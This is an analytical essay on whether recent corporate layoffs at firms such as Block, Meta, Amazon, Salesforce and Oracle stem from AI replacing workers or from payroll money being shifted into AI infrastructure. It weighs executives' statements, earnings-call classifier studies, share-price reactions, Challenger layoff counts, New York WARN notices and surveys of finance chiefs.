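Block's explanation was much closer to pure substitution. On 26 February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that the payments company would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Fortune (2026) quotes his post crediting "intelligence tools" that Block was building and using, together with "smaller and flatter teams". Block had much less reason than Meta to move payroll money into infrastructure, because it is not one of the big builders of data centres.

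Dorsey's explanation implies that 6,000 people can do all the work that 10,000 did, which would require each to produce two-thirds more. Zuckerberg has claimed that output per engineer at Meta rose 30% from early 2025, enough to maintain the same output with about 23% fewer engineers. He put the gain among the heaviest users of AI tools at 80%, so a two-thirds gain is conceivable for some programmers. It is much harder to believe for an entire company, including its lawyers and recruiters. Some of Block's work probably stopped, or had never needed so many people.

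Block also had older reasons to shrink. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, with repeated job cuts often tied to annual performance reviews, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Bersin (2026), in *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether*, argues that many companies use AI as an excuse for tougher performance management. He cites Business Insider interviews with seven Block employees, none of whom knew exactly how the transformation would work. Seven is a small sample, and ordinary employees might not know the plan, but some of them should have noticed if AI had already taken over two-fifths of the work.

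Dorsey also presented the layoff as partly anticipatory. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, and said he would rather act now than "be forced into it reactively", as Quartz reports.

Within weeks of laying off 4,000 people, Block rehired about four of them, in engineering, recruiting and other departments. One of them said the company had blamed a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). Four rehires are far too few to show that Block regretted the cut, and a few weeks is too soon to tell. A company that had cut too deeply might also hire contractors, who would not appear in its headcount.

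### Amazon

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2025 that neither finances nor, at that point, AI had driven the company's layoffs. He blamed culture, saying the company had added too many layers as it grew. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026, bringing the total since October to more than 30,000, and again blamed bureaucracy, as Rogelberg reported in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (2026).

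Jassy's denial covered only the present. By the following spring he was describing how five engineers with AI coding tools had rebuilt a service in 65 days. He said the job would once have taken 40 to 50 people about a year, according to *Tens of Thousands of Tech Workers Are Being Laid Off in 2026* (Lair, 2026). That is about one person-year of work instead of 40 or more. Jassy chose the example and his company sells AI services, so it is probably close to the best case. Still, it suggests that substitution could explain future cuts better than it explained those of 2025.

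His denial of a financial motive could be compatible with reallocation, depending on what he meant. People usually call a layoff financially driven when the company needs the money to survive or to meet a target. Amazon was profitable but could still have preferred to spend money on data centres rather than staff, which fits its internal account of the cuts.

If Amazon made the cuts to reduce bureaucracy, managers and staff who coordinate between teams should have lost their jobs at a higher rate than other employees, including those whose work AI does well. Amazon's total headcount is little help in testing any of this. The company employs around 1.5 million people, mostly in warehouses and delivery, so 30,000 office jobs are about 2% of its staff, and seasonal hiring could easily hide the loss.

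### Salesforce and Oracle

Salesforce has the strongest case for substitution because the jobs it cut match the work that AI took over. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because it needed fewer people. He said AI agents were handling about half of its customer conversations. The 44% cut is close to what one would expect if AI did half of the work.

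The match is less close than it appears because a chatbot tends to resolve the simplest questions, so half of the conversations may be much less than half of the work. Salesforce also said that it had moved hundreds of support employees into other departments and had stopped replacing some who left. Support jobs therefore fell by 4,000, but fewer than 4,000 people were dismissed. Benioff sells the same AI agents to other companies, so his account of the cut also advertises them. He has since promised to hire 1,000 new graduates to show that AI won't end entry-level work, according to Fortune. Those hires could raise Salesforce's total headcount without restoring any support jobs.

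Oracle's cuts fit reallocation better. The Next Web described them as a way to fund a $156 billion commitment to AI infrastructure. In March it put the number of cuts at up to 30,000, well above the 21,000 that the Financial Times later reported for the year. Oracle has a lower credit rating than Meta, so borrowing costs it more and a dollar saved on payroll is worth more to it. But the employee who said Oracle had made staff train their own replacement was describing substitution. Data on cuts by team would make it easier to separate the two explanations. Teams that had trained AI tools on their own work should have lost more people than comparable teams if the cuts were substitution, and about as many if they were reallocation.

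### Cisco, Dell and Bank of America

Cisco's 2024 layoffs are a useful comparison because AI agents could do very little office work unaided at the time. Quartz reports that the chief executive, Chuck Robbins, said Cisco was "shifting hundreds of millions of dollars" into AI and other growing parts of the business, and that the finance chief used the word "reallocating". Cisco makes networking equipment, and growing a product line usually means hiring engineers and salespeople, so this kind of reallocation, unlike Meta's, can leave a company about as large as before.

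Companies make many job cuts without citing AI as a reason. The computer maker Dell reduced its workforce by about 11,000, or 10%, in its 2026 financial year, its third consecutive cut of about that size. In its annual report, Dell attributed the reduction to "disciplined cost management" alongside its modernization plans. Meanwhile, revenue in the division that sells AI servers and other infrastructure grew by 40%. Dell may have moved money from one business to another, as Cisco did, but a count of AI-attributed layoffs would probably leave out Dell's cuts.

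Bank of America's managers, by contrast, claim substitution but need few layoffs to achieve it. The bank has said that using AI to write code "saves us about 2,000 people", which is its own estimate of how many more people it would otherwise need. Its finance chief said it could decide not to hire and "let the headcount drift down". The bank is not among the companies spending heavily on data centres, so reallocation to infrastructure is an unlikely explanation.

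### Why executives name AI or deny it

OpenAI's Sam Altman said at a summit in India in February 2026 that both AI washing and real displacement were happening, though he did not know the proportions, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*. Both claims suit the head of an AI company, since the first deflects blame for current layoffs and the second implies that the product works. He is probably right, though, because the layoffs at Block and Salesforce seem to involve different mixtures of the two.

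Executives have a reason to name AI when they speak to investors because, as Gal argues, investors prefer an AI story to an admitted mistake. Block's shares rose more than 20% in premarket trading after Dorsey's announcement, as Kurtenbach reported in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (2026). Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, and Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, also think that some companies use AI to make bad news sound better, though neither has direct evidence of what any particular executive was thinking.

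When executives address employees, they have the opposite incentive, which is to say that AI tools are not behind the layoffs, whether or not they are. Meta needed its employees' help to build the agents. It had assigned engineers to write puzzles as training data, and it required American staff to run software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse clicks. Many concluded that they were training their replacements. Favourable responses in Meta's internal survey fell from 74% to 55%, and Meta paused the tracking in June.

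Companies also have legal and political reasons to be cautious about attributing layoffs to AI. Twenty-six employees have sued Meta, alleging that its AI systems singled out workers on medical leave for dismissal. Politicians who want to tax or restrict automation can easily cite a company that says software replaced thousands of its staff. Meta's customers may also dislike hearing that AI replaced workers. On the April call, Zuckerberg said AI would "amplify" people's abilities and not replace them, three months after he and his colleagues had planned to hand employees' work to agents. Meta has since run advertisements saying it is betting on people.

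Capital reallocation can sound like an admission that a company dismissed people whose work still needed doing, but it also appeals to some investors. Li raised Meta's forecast for capital spending by up to $10 billion and told investors on the same call that a smaller workforce would offset the company's investments. Investors who were worried about the spending wanted to hear about savings. Her explanation may be accurate, but she had a motive for giving it, just as Dorsey had a motive for crediting AI.

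Documents that managers write for one another before a layoff are better evidence than public statements, because they aren't written to please outsiders. Meta's planning papers showed an intention to replace workers that its public statements had left out. But managers draft many scenarios they never adopt, and Meta says the 60% cuts were one of them.

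## Studies of earnings calls and share prices

A single executive's account of a layoff is weak evidence, because executives adjust it to their audience. Researchers have therefore studied thousands of companies at once. Some search transcripts of earnings calls, in which a listed company's managers present quarterly results and take analysts' questions. They then look at what happened to staff and sales at the companies that talked about using AI. Others use share prices, which reflect what investors expect AI to do to a company and what they think of its layoffs.

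### Turning transcripts into data

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (2026), Jonathan Rice of the Central Bank of Ireland and Giulia Maria Guerrini of the European Central Bank started with 340,361 earnings calls from 2010 to 2025. They first searched for 176 terms, from "machine learning" to the names of particular AI models, and kept each sentence that contained one, along with the sentences before and after it. That left about 280,000 sentences, many of which gave no information about the company's own use of AI, such as one in which a firm called SES AI welcomed people to its call.

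In the second step, a language model classified each sentence by whether it showed the company itself using AI. To check the model, the researchers labelled 500 randomly chosen sentences by hand. They tried six OpenAI models with three versions of the instructions and chose GPT-4.1-mini, which agreed with the hand labels on 87.2% of the sentences. Agreement was at least 94% where the model's confidence score was 90 or more, and 71% where it was in the 70s.

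Even at 87% accuracy, the model can easily mislabel a call, because one accepted sentence is enough to mark the whole call as showing AI use. In a March 2026 draft of the study, where accuracy was 86%, the model wrongly accepted about 49 of the 238 sentences that people had rejected, or one in five. If a manager makes three idle remarks about AI in a call, the chance that the model accepts at least one is about 50%, assuming the errors are independent. The June version therefore counts a company as an adopter only after two consecutive quarters with an accepted sentence. If managers make three idle remarks in every call, this cuts the risk of a false count to about 25% for any given pair of quarters. By the end of 2025, 2,756 companies had met the stricter rule.

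### What happened after companies adopted AI

Rice and Guerrini linked the calls to quarterly accounts for 13,331 listed companies worldwide. Adopters were larger than other companies before they adopted, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of AI with the effect of size. The researchers paired each adopter with a company in the same sector that never adopted and had similar size, profit margins, debt and recent growth. They found 1,296 good pairs.

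Over the three years studied after adoption, employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly at the adopters than at the companies paired with them. A company that would have expanded its staff by 4% a year expanded by 3% instead, so after three years its staff was about 3% smaller than it would have been. Many companies could manage that without dismissing anyone. Employment in the two groups had grown at about the same rate in the year and a half before adoption, so there was no sign that the gap was already opening.

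This result depends heavily on the pairing. In the March draft, comparing adopters with all non-adopters gave a gap of only 0.2 points, which could easily have been chance, and pairing raised it to 1.1. Rice and Guerrini argue that the adopters' stronger growth had hidden the effect. That is plausible, but researchers can only pair companies on what appears in their accounts, which usually don't show plans to restructure.

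The table gives the difference in annual growth between adopters and their pairs, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if adoption had no effect.

| Adopters | Employment | Revenue | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, whole period | −1.0* | −1.1* | −0.2 |
| Before late 2022 | −0.3 | −1.8* | −1.4* |
| From late 2022 | −0.7* | +0.7 | +1.6 |
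| US technology firms | −1.4* | −2.4* | −1.2 |
| All other firms | −0.8* | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Small firms | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Mid-sized firms | −1.9* | −1.8* | +0.1 |
| Large firms | −0.5 | −1.2* | −0.7 |

The researchers most emphasize the split at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Before then, adopters fell behind their pairs on revenue and kept their staff, as expected of companies paying for a technology that had not yet helped them. From late 2022, adopters kept up with their pairs on revenue while adding fewer people. Rice and Guerrini read this as the start of AI substitution, and it matches the task model's prediction of steady output from fewer workers. They add that companies had by then shifted towards using AI internally, where it is more likely to take over employees' work.

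The evidence for a change in employment is weaker than for a change in revenue. The estimated employment gap before late 2022 was 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so it could have been as large as the 0.7-point gap found afterwards. The rise in revenue per employee is only marginally significant, since chance would produce one that large 5% to 10% of the time. Adopters' profit margins also improved, but they were already diverging from those of the firms they were paired with before adoption, so AI may not be the reason.

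### Using AI or paying for it

The instructions to the language model defined adoption as "deploying, using, implementing, integrating, piloting, or investing in AI". A company whose chatbot answers half of its customers' questions counts as an adopter, and so does a company that is only spending money on AI. When the software maker Atlassian cut 1,600 jobs in March 2026 to "self-fund further investment in AI", as The Irish Times reported, it was describing reallocation, but the classifier would probably have recorded adoption. Slower employment growth after "adoption" could therefore come from either substitution or reallocation.

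The results for US technology firms look more like reallocation. Compared with paired companies that were similar but said nothing about AI, their revenue grew 2.4 points more slowly and their employment 1.4 points more slowly, and revenue per employee did not rise. If AI had taken over the work, sales should have held up, but these firms seem to have been contracting, or at least growing less than their pairs. Rice and Guerrini do not split the technology firms at late 2022, so the most recent adopters might look different.

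Mid-sized companies had the largest fall in employment growth, 1.9 points, and their debt rose by 2.9 percentage points of assets relative to their pairs. A firm that borrows more and still has to slow its hiring may have reached the limit of what lenders will provide, like the financially constrained manufacturers in Giroud and Mueller's study. But the mid-sized companies' revenue growth fell by almost as much as their employment growth, and a company with weak sales might borrow to cover the shortfall and cut staff regardless of what it was doing with AI. The large firms, which include the main builders of data centres, had no clear fall in employment growth and no rise in debt.

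Rice and Guerrini repeated the analysis using only sentences that the model had labelled with a confidence of 90 or more, which should remove companies that had barely used AI. The fall in employment growth nearly doubled, from 1.4 to 2.7 points, on a simpler estimate than the one in the table. They take this as a sign that errors in the data had hidden part of the effect. But the fall in revenue growth also doubled, from 2 to 4 points, which is hard to explain if the remaining companies are mainly replacing workers with AI.

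The other check compares companies by how they used AI. Substitution should be strongest where companies use AI in their own operations and weakest where they only build it into their products. In the March draft, employment growth fell by 0.9 points among companies with internal uses only and by 1.3 points among those with AI products only, and chance could explain the difference. This is a poor test, because the model identified the kind of use correctly in only 68% of sentences.

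Rice and Guerrini acknowledge the main objection, which is that a company may begin restructuring at about the time it begins talking about AI, and nothing in its accounts would reveal the plan. In March they thought the evidence fitted restructuring better than efficiency, since employment and revenue were slowing together. By June they favoured substitution for the years since ChatGPT, because the revenue gap had closed. The later interpretation is reasonable for the average adopter, but it doesn't apply to American technology companies, whose layoffs have attracted the most attention.

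### What a better classifier would need

To separate the two causes, a classifier would need at least four labels for what managers say about AI: it already does a particular task, they expect it to do one, the company is spending money on it, or the company sells it to others. The classifier would also need to mark any statement that links one of these to headcount. Many sentences would get more than one label.

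One of the three sets of instructions that Rice and Guerrini tested told the model to ignore spending on data centres unless the company said the centres would run its own AI systems. With these instructions, the model was right on 86.6% of the hand-labelled sentences in the draft, against 86% with the instructions they chose, which had the advantage of producing a confidence score. Excluding general data-centre spending apparently would not have reduced accuracy.

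*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026), a study of how remote work prepared companies for generative AI, uses a multi-stage classifier to separate a company's own use of AI from AI products and remarks about the market. The industries where managers most often described using generative AI were largely those that mentioned it most in job advertisements, which suggests that the managers' statements had some substance. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) similarly separates statements about AI already in operation from plans, opportunities and risks. Neither study was designed to test whether a company was cutting jobs to pay for AI.

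The hand-checked sample would also have to be much larger. Of the 500 sentences that Rice and Guerrini labelled, only 24 described purely internal use. At that rate, finding 200 examples would mean labelling more than 4,000 sentences, and sentences that connect AI to job cuts are probably rarer still. Searching first for words such as "headcount" and "restructuring" and sampling from those passages would be more efficient. The model's input should also include the whole exchange between analyst and manager, because one sentence of context on either side may leave out the analyst's question.

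Even a perfect classifier would record only what managers say. Ma and his colleagues measured the tone of managers' remarks about AI in about 10,000 earnings calls and found it consistently optimistic, with no significant relationship to productivity (Ma 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*). Researchers would therefore need to combine the labels with figures from company accounts. Rice and Guerrini's financial data include each company's total capex, so they could compare companies that say AI does the work and have steady capex with companies that say they are funding AI and have rising capex. If the statements are accurate, sales should hold up better in the first group.

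### Annual reports and headcount

Companies have more reason to be careful in their annual reports to American regulators, because the law forbids materially false statements in them. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 510 large companies based on these reports from 2016 to 2025. Scores ranged from 1 (no sign of using AI) to 5 (AI at the core of strategy and operations). In 2025, 21% of the companies scored 4 or 5, and two-thirds of those were technology companies.

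Technology companies employed more people as their scores rose. Those with a score of 5 had over a third more staff than those with a score of 1, after adjusting for fixed differences between companies and for changes common to all companies in a given year. Outside technology, companies with scores of 2 to 4 had 2% to 6% fewer staff, and the few that scored 5 had about 20% more.

The larger workforces don't show that AI creates jobs. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that large companies adopt AI sooner, since they have more data and can spread the cost over more sales, and they warn against treating any of the results as cause and effect. They also did not match adopters with similar companies, a step that turned a negligible difference into a fall in Rice and Guerrini's draft. The data stop in 2025, before most of the layoffs at Oracle, Block and Meta. The study suggests only that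 deep use of AI and a growing workforce went together at big technology companies until then.

The scoring has the same ambiguity as the earnings-call classifier. Meta received a 5 for a paragraph that describes both its AI investments and the tools that make its product development more efficient. The investments fit the reallocation explanation, while the efficiency tools fit the substitution explanation.

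Yu and colleagues found no significant link between a company's AI score and its capex as a share of revenue, once they adjusted for fixed differences between companies. Most companies rent AI through cloud services, and those fees count as running costs rather than capex. The surge in capex came from fewer than half a dozen companies over two years. Even if those companies had cut jobs to pay for data centres, an average over 500 companies would barely change. Large samples can therefore provide some evidence about substitution across the economy, but very little about reallocation at the companies building the infrastructure.

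Capital reallocation therefore cannot explain much of the slowdown among Rice and Guerrini's 1,296 adopters. A typical adopter's AI spending goes on software, engineers and consultants. That spending can also squeeze payroll, but it is much smaller than the cost of a data centre.

### Inferring exposure to AI from share prices

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, avoided the wording problem by using share prices instead of managers' statements to measure which companies investors expect AI agents to affect. AI agents are systems that carry out several steps of work by themselves, using other software as they go. The researchers calculated weekly growth in agent use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. They then estimated how much each company's share price tended to move, apart from the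 general market, in weeks when agent use grew quickly. They did the same with a measure of general AI use.

This gave each company two scores, one for exposure to agents and one for exposure to AI broadly. Borri and colleagues compared the scores with later changes in job advertisements at 1,784 listed American companies. Companies with agent scores one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. Broad exposure did not predict fewer advertisements once the researchers controlled for agent exposure.

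Companies with one standard deviation more broad exposure, meaning that investors tied them to the AI boom in general, had capex growth about 9% higher but did not advertise fewer jobs. This counts against the idea that AI investment generally crowds out hiring within the same company. Companies that investors tied to agents advertised fewer jobs without investing more, which is what substitution predicts.

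The researchers also looked at the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, in September 2025. Before the release, trends in job advertisements were similar at companies with high and low exposure to agents. Over the next six months, growth in advertisements was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. The decline came from junior and mid-level jobs, with no clear change for senior ones. It hardly affected advertisements that asked for skill with AI tools. Across-the-board cuts to save cash would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

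One reason for caution is that job advertisements measure hiring plans. A company can advertise for AI engineers in the same month that it dismisses recruiters, so reallocation might not reduce its total number of advertisements. The result is also an average over 1,784 companies, only a handful of which build data centres on a large scale. The largest decline, 7.5%, was in the health industry, which is surprising because about a third of the activity on OpenRouter was coding. The share-price measure may reflect something besides AI agents there. The researchers checked the measure against later earnings calls and found that companies with higher agent exposure were more likely to mention AI agents, but only by about 1.5 percentage points.

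### How investors react to layoffs

In principle, the share price on the day of a layoff could help distinguish AI substitution from capital reallocation. Suppose a company worth $100 billion pays its staff $5 billion a year and dismisses a tenth of them. If AI does all of their work, annual profits rise by $500 million before tax and about $400 million after it. Investors who value the company at 20 times its profits should add $8 billion, or 8%, to its market value. If the company spends the savings on data centres, its market value should change only by the difference between what investors think the data centres are worth and what they cost.

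Ma and his colleagues, whose study linked job cuts to employees' worsening view of AI, also examined how share prices reacted to five years of layoff announcements. Ma teaches at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues include the doctoral student Yuye Ding, according to Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*. They found that the average return on AI-related layoff announcements was close to zero, well below 8%, and that the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. Block's share price jump was an exception.

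A flat share-price reaction is consistent with reallocation, but it has other explanations. Investors may have already expected the cut, or they may doubt that AI can do the work. They may also take the layoff as a sign that business is worse than they thought, which would offset the savings. The announcement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation applies.

Ma's findings on timing are more informative. Announcements of AI investments and of AI-attributed layoffs became more frequent together, and some companies cut staff before they invested, to free up money for AI. Those companies can't have been responding to savings from AI they had not yet bought, so their cuts fit reallocation or anticipatory layoffs. Ma does not say how many companies did this. He thinks most companies cut staff because they were under pressure to show investors a return on money they had already spent.

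The Financial Times looked at a longer period after the announcements. The Irish Times reports that fewer than half of the job cuts announced in the year to August 2026 lifted the company's share price the next day, and that companies that cited AI then trailed the technology-heavy Nasdaq by almost 10% over 30 trading days. *为AI投资腾资金* (叶, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the Financial Times analysis, puts the gap at only about 4% for technology companies that gave other reasons.

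Naming AI does not necessarily cost a company 6% of its value. Many of the companies making these cuts sell software, and investors sold software shares heavily in 2026 because they feared AI would replace software products. Those companies had the most reason to mention AI, and their shares might have fallen anyway. Comparing them with software companies that made no cuts would be more convincing than comparing them with the whole index.

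Simple counts of winners and losers have the same problem. Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026) reports a CNBC tally in which 13 of 23 companies that linked layoffs to AI were trading lower in mid-May than on the day they announced the cuts. Salesforce was down about 32%, although it has one of the best claims to have replaced workers with AI. Its shares probably fell for reasons other than doubt that a chatbot could answer support questions.

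Goldman Sachs has more direct evidence on financing. Its analysts matched layoff announcements with companies' comments in earnings season. *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*, from Particle.news, reports that shares fell by about 2% on average after layoffs that companies linked to automation or restructuring. Compared with others in their industries, the companies making cuts had faster growth in capex, debt and interest costs, and slower growth in profits. This could mean that the spending had begun to squeeze payroll, but it could also mean that the companies were simply doing badly, because weak profits lead to borrowing and layoffs even without AI.

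Share prices are better evidence of the incentive to blame AI than of the cause of any layoff. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, told the Financial Times that many companies announced cuts to "impress" investors. On average the cuts have not impressed them, at least recently, though a manager who remembers the jump in Block's share price might still think it worth trying. If investors now punish companies for mentioning AI, a company that has replaced people with software may prefer to call it a reorganisation. 叶 suggests that this is partly why Amazon and Microsoft have said that AI was not the deciding factor in their cuts. A count of AI layoffs based on employers' stated reasons would miss any that were called reorganisations.

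## Layoff counts and surveys of executives

Most headlines about AI layoffs rely on one monthly report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm works from employers' announcements, so any incentive employers have to word them a certain way can affect its totals. Surveys of executives avoid part of that problem, because a finance chief filling in a questionnaire isn't trying to persuade shareholders or staff. But the main surveys focus mostly on what AI does to jobs, and less on how companies find the money for it.

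### How Challenger counts announced cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas collects job-cut plans from US-based employers and totals them by month, industry, state and reason. It draws partly on the mass-layoff notices that employers file with state labour departments, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026). In October 2025 it tracked nearly 450 plans covering 153,074 jobs (*Challenger Report October 2025*, 2025). The average plan covered about 340 jobs, so one very large company can dominate a month's total.

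Some of the "cuts" are early-retirement offers, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), and the firm finds some of them in company filings instead of press releases. Oracle began laying people off in March but published no total for the firm to use.

The March report sorts the first quarter's 217,362 cuts into 21 categories by reason, from bankruptcy to the expiry of a tax credit for electric vehicles. The categories add up to the total, so each cut apparently gets a single reason. If a company shuts an office because AI now does some of the work there, each lost job could be counted under closings, restructuring, cost-cutting or AI. AI has had its own category since 2023, separate from "Technological Update (automation)", which held only 1,353 cuts in the quarter.

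Dell's case suggests that Challenger's AI category can also include companies that did not blame AI. Challenger reported that Dell accounted for most of the 18,720 technology cuts in March, which means more than 9,000. The only reasons with that many cuts that month were AI, with 15,341, and closings, with 13,931. Dell was not closing, so unless Challenger divided Dell's cuts among several reasons, it counted them under AI, although Dell had blamed costs in its annual report. Challenger's staff may have read Dell's modernization plans as a reference to AI. If so, without Dell, AI would have accounted for fewer than 6,000 cuts that month and would not have been the leading reason.

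The count can also miss companies where AI may have played a part. The AI category totaled 12,304 cuts for January and February 2026, so it cannot have included the 16,000 that Amazon announced in January.

### The AI-attributed series

Employers cited AI for 54,836 announced cuts in 2025. From January to November 2026 they cited it for 142,393, or 21% of all cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The table combines the firm's monthly reports with annual figures that Kandasamy (2026) compiled in *GAGI*, a paper on measuring living standards. Some 2026 rows come from subtracting one cumulative total from the next.

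| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (AI counted from May) | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–February 2026 | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June–July 2026 | 24,999 | 79,278 | 32% |
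| August–September 2026 | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

(The March report gives a cumulative total of 107,094 since 2023, but the rows above add up to 99,470 by then, and the firm's later totals agree with the lower number.)

A sharp drop in government cuts explains only a small part of the rise in AI's share between 2025 and 2026. Without the roughly 300,000 government cuts of 2025, AI's share that year would still have been only about 6%.

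The monthly figures are too erratic to track changes in what AI can do. November's count was over 16 times October's because a few large employers happened to announce their plans that month, not because AI had become that much better at office work. In December 2025, employers had named AI as the reason for just 142 cuts.

Procter & Gamble was probably the largest of them. Its plan to shrink the workforce that makes and ships its goods runs to 2030, and it named AI among its reasons. Blumenfeld reports that consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and that Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. The firm that compiles these counts lists a cut either where it happens or at the company's head office, so most of Ohio's total may come from this one plan.

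If Challenger counted 15,000 cuts at Procter & Gamble and attributed them all to AI, its AI count for November would include all 15,000. Without them, the count would have been about 6,000, still nearly five times October's. Spread evenly, the reduction would be only 300 to 400 jobs a month. Retirements and resignations could cover a good part of a reduction that slow, and the company could revise its target before 2030.

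Haver Analytics' *Challenger Layoffs Remained High* (2009) noted that employers achieve many announced cuts through attrition or early retirement, and that some never happen. Still, over the preceding ten years, announced cuts had tended to rise when payroll employment weakened, with an inverse correlation of 67%. The total is therefore a reasonable gauge of the job market as a whole, but this correlation doesn't show whether employers' stated reasons for the cuts are accurate.

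### Two causes in one category

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, has been fairly open about what the AI category contains. In the March report he said companies were "shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs", which is capital reallocation. He also said AI was actually replacing roles at technology companies, where it can write code, which is substitution. The following month he commented on technology companies that often cited their AI spending when they announced cuts. Blumenfeld reported him as saying that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles".

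A company that dismisses programmers because AI writes its code and a company that dismisses recruiters to buy chips can appear in the same row of the published layoff tables, and nothing in the tables separates them. The reports give cuts by industry and by reason, but they don't show how many of each industry's cuts fall under each reason.

At least 14,000 of the 20,992 job cuts attributed to AI in November came from outside the technology industry, even if technology companies blamed AI for all 6,949 of their own cuts. Andy Challenger said the new names were insurers and makers of consumer products. The insurer Allstate, for example, cited AI as a factor. Such companies aren't building AI data centres, so reallocation to infrastructure probably doesn't explain most of November's count. A cut that runs to 2030 does look anticipatory, however, because the company is committing itself to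 savings from automation it hasn't yet installed.

In May, by contrast, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts, enough to account for almost all of the 38,579 that employers linked to AI. Reallocation could explain a large part of May's AI-linked cuts but very little of November's. The yearly total combines figures that may have quite different causes.

### Official layoffs

Employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October 2026, according to official figures that Carter (2026) reported in *Job Market*. That month, they announced 1,265 cuts that they blamed on AI, fewer than one for every thousand layoffs and discharges.

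The official survey does not record why employers lay people off, so analysts have to look for AI's effect in the total, where it would be easy to miss. If employers had carried out all 142,393 AI-attributed cuts of 2026 by the end of November, those cuts would be less than 1% of layoffs in that period. Monthly layoffs fell from about 1.7 million in July to 1.567 million in October, a drop several times larger than the number of cuts attributed to AI in November.

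Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, said that mass replacement of workers by AI does not appear in the labour data, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). She is right about replacement on a very large scale, but the same data could not rule out 100,000 real AI layoffs, which would go unnoticed among more than 17 million other layoffs.

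### New York's question to employers

Since March 2025, New York State's labour department has asked employers planning mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The question is a checkbox on the notice they must file under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. An employer that ticks it must name the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

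In just under a year, New York State received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none cited AI, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI tools, as HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) noted. There were still no notices citing AI in December 2026, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

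Employers attributed 4.5% of the job cuts announced in 2025 to AI, according to Challenger. At that share, they would have named AI for about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers in the New York notices. AI-attributed cuts are concentrated at a few companies, so the New York number could easily have been lower, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for none of the 162 employers naming AI.

Honest reporting could explain part of the difference. New York asks whether technology contributed to a layoff, which most readers would take to mean automation. A company that closes a team to pay for data centres could leave the box blank and still truthfully tell investors that it was cutting jobs because of AI. That layoff would appear in Challenger's AI count but not in New York's. Amazon left the box blank, which is consistent with its public position that AI did not cause its cuts.

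Employers had practical reasons to leave the box blank too. The legislature never amended the WARN Act to include the question, so employers may not know whether they have to answer it. They have no definition of automation, and it is unclear whether AI has to be the main cause or only one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". An employer gains nothing by ticking it, and the answer goes into a public record that a union or a dismissed worker's lawyer could use.

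The New York result is poor evidence that AI caused no layoffs, because identical answers from every employer can't show which companies automated. It is better evidence that companies describe the same cut differently to the state and to investors. Connecticut has required similar disclosures since October, and California will do so from July 2027.

### What finance chiefs expect

Surveys can cover jobs that disappear without an announcement. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed one in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They drew mainly on The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and received 748 responses from senior finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees, and 22% of the firms had at least 500.

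On average, the executives reported that AI had essentially no effect on their total employment in 2025. For 2026, firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% (the Atlanta Fed's *How might AI change the workplace* (2026) gives 0.8%), while smaller firms expected to grow slightly. This difference by size appeared only among firms that invested in AI.

Baslandze and colleagues turned these answers into an estimate of 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026. Each executive had picked a range, such as a decrease of 1% to 5%, and the researchers used the midpoint, 3% in this case. They then weighted the firms to match the American economy by sector and size, and gave more weight to firms with more employees. Finally, they multiplied each sector's average by the number of workers in that sector.

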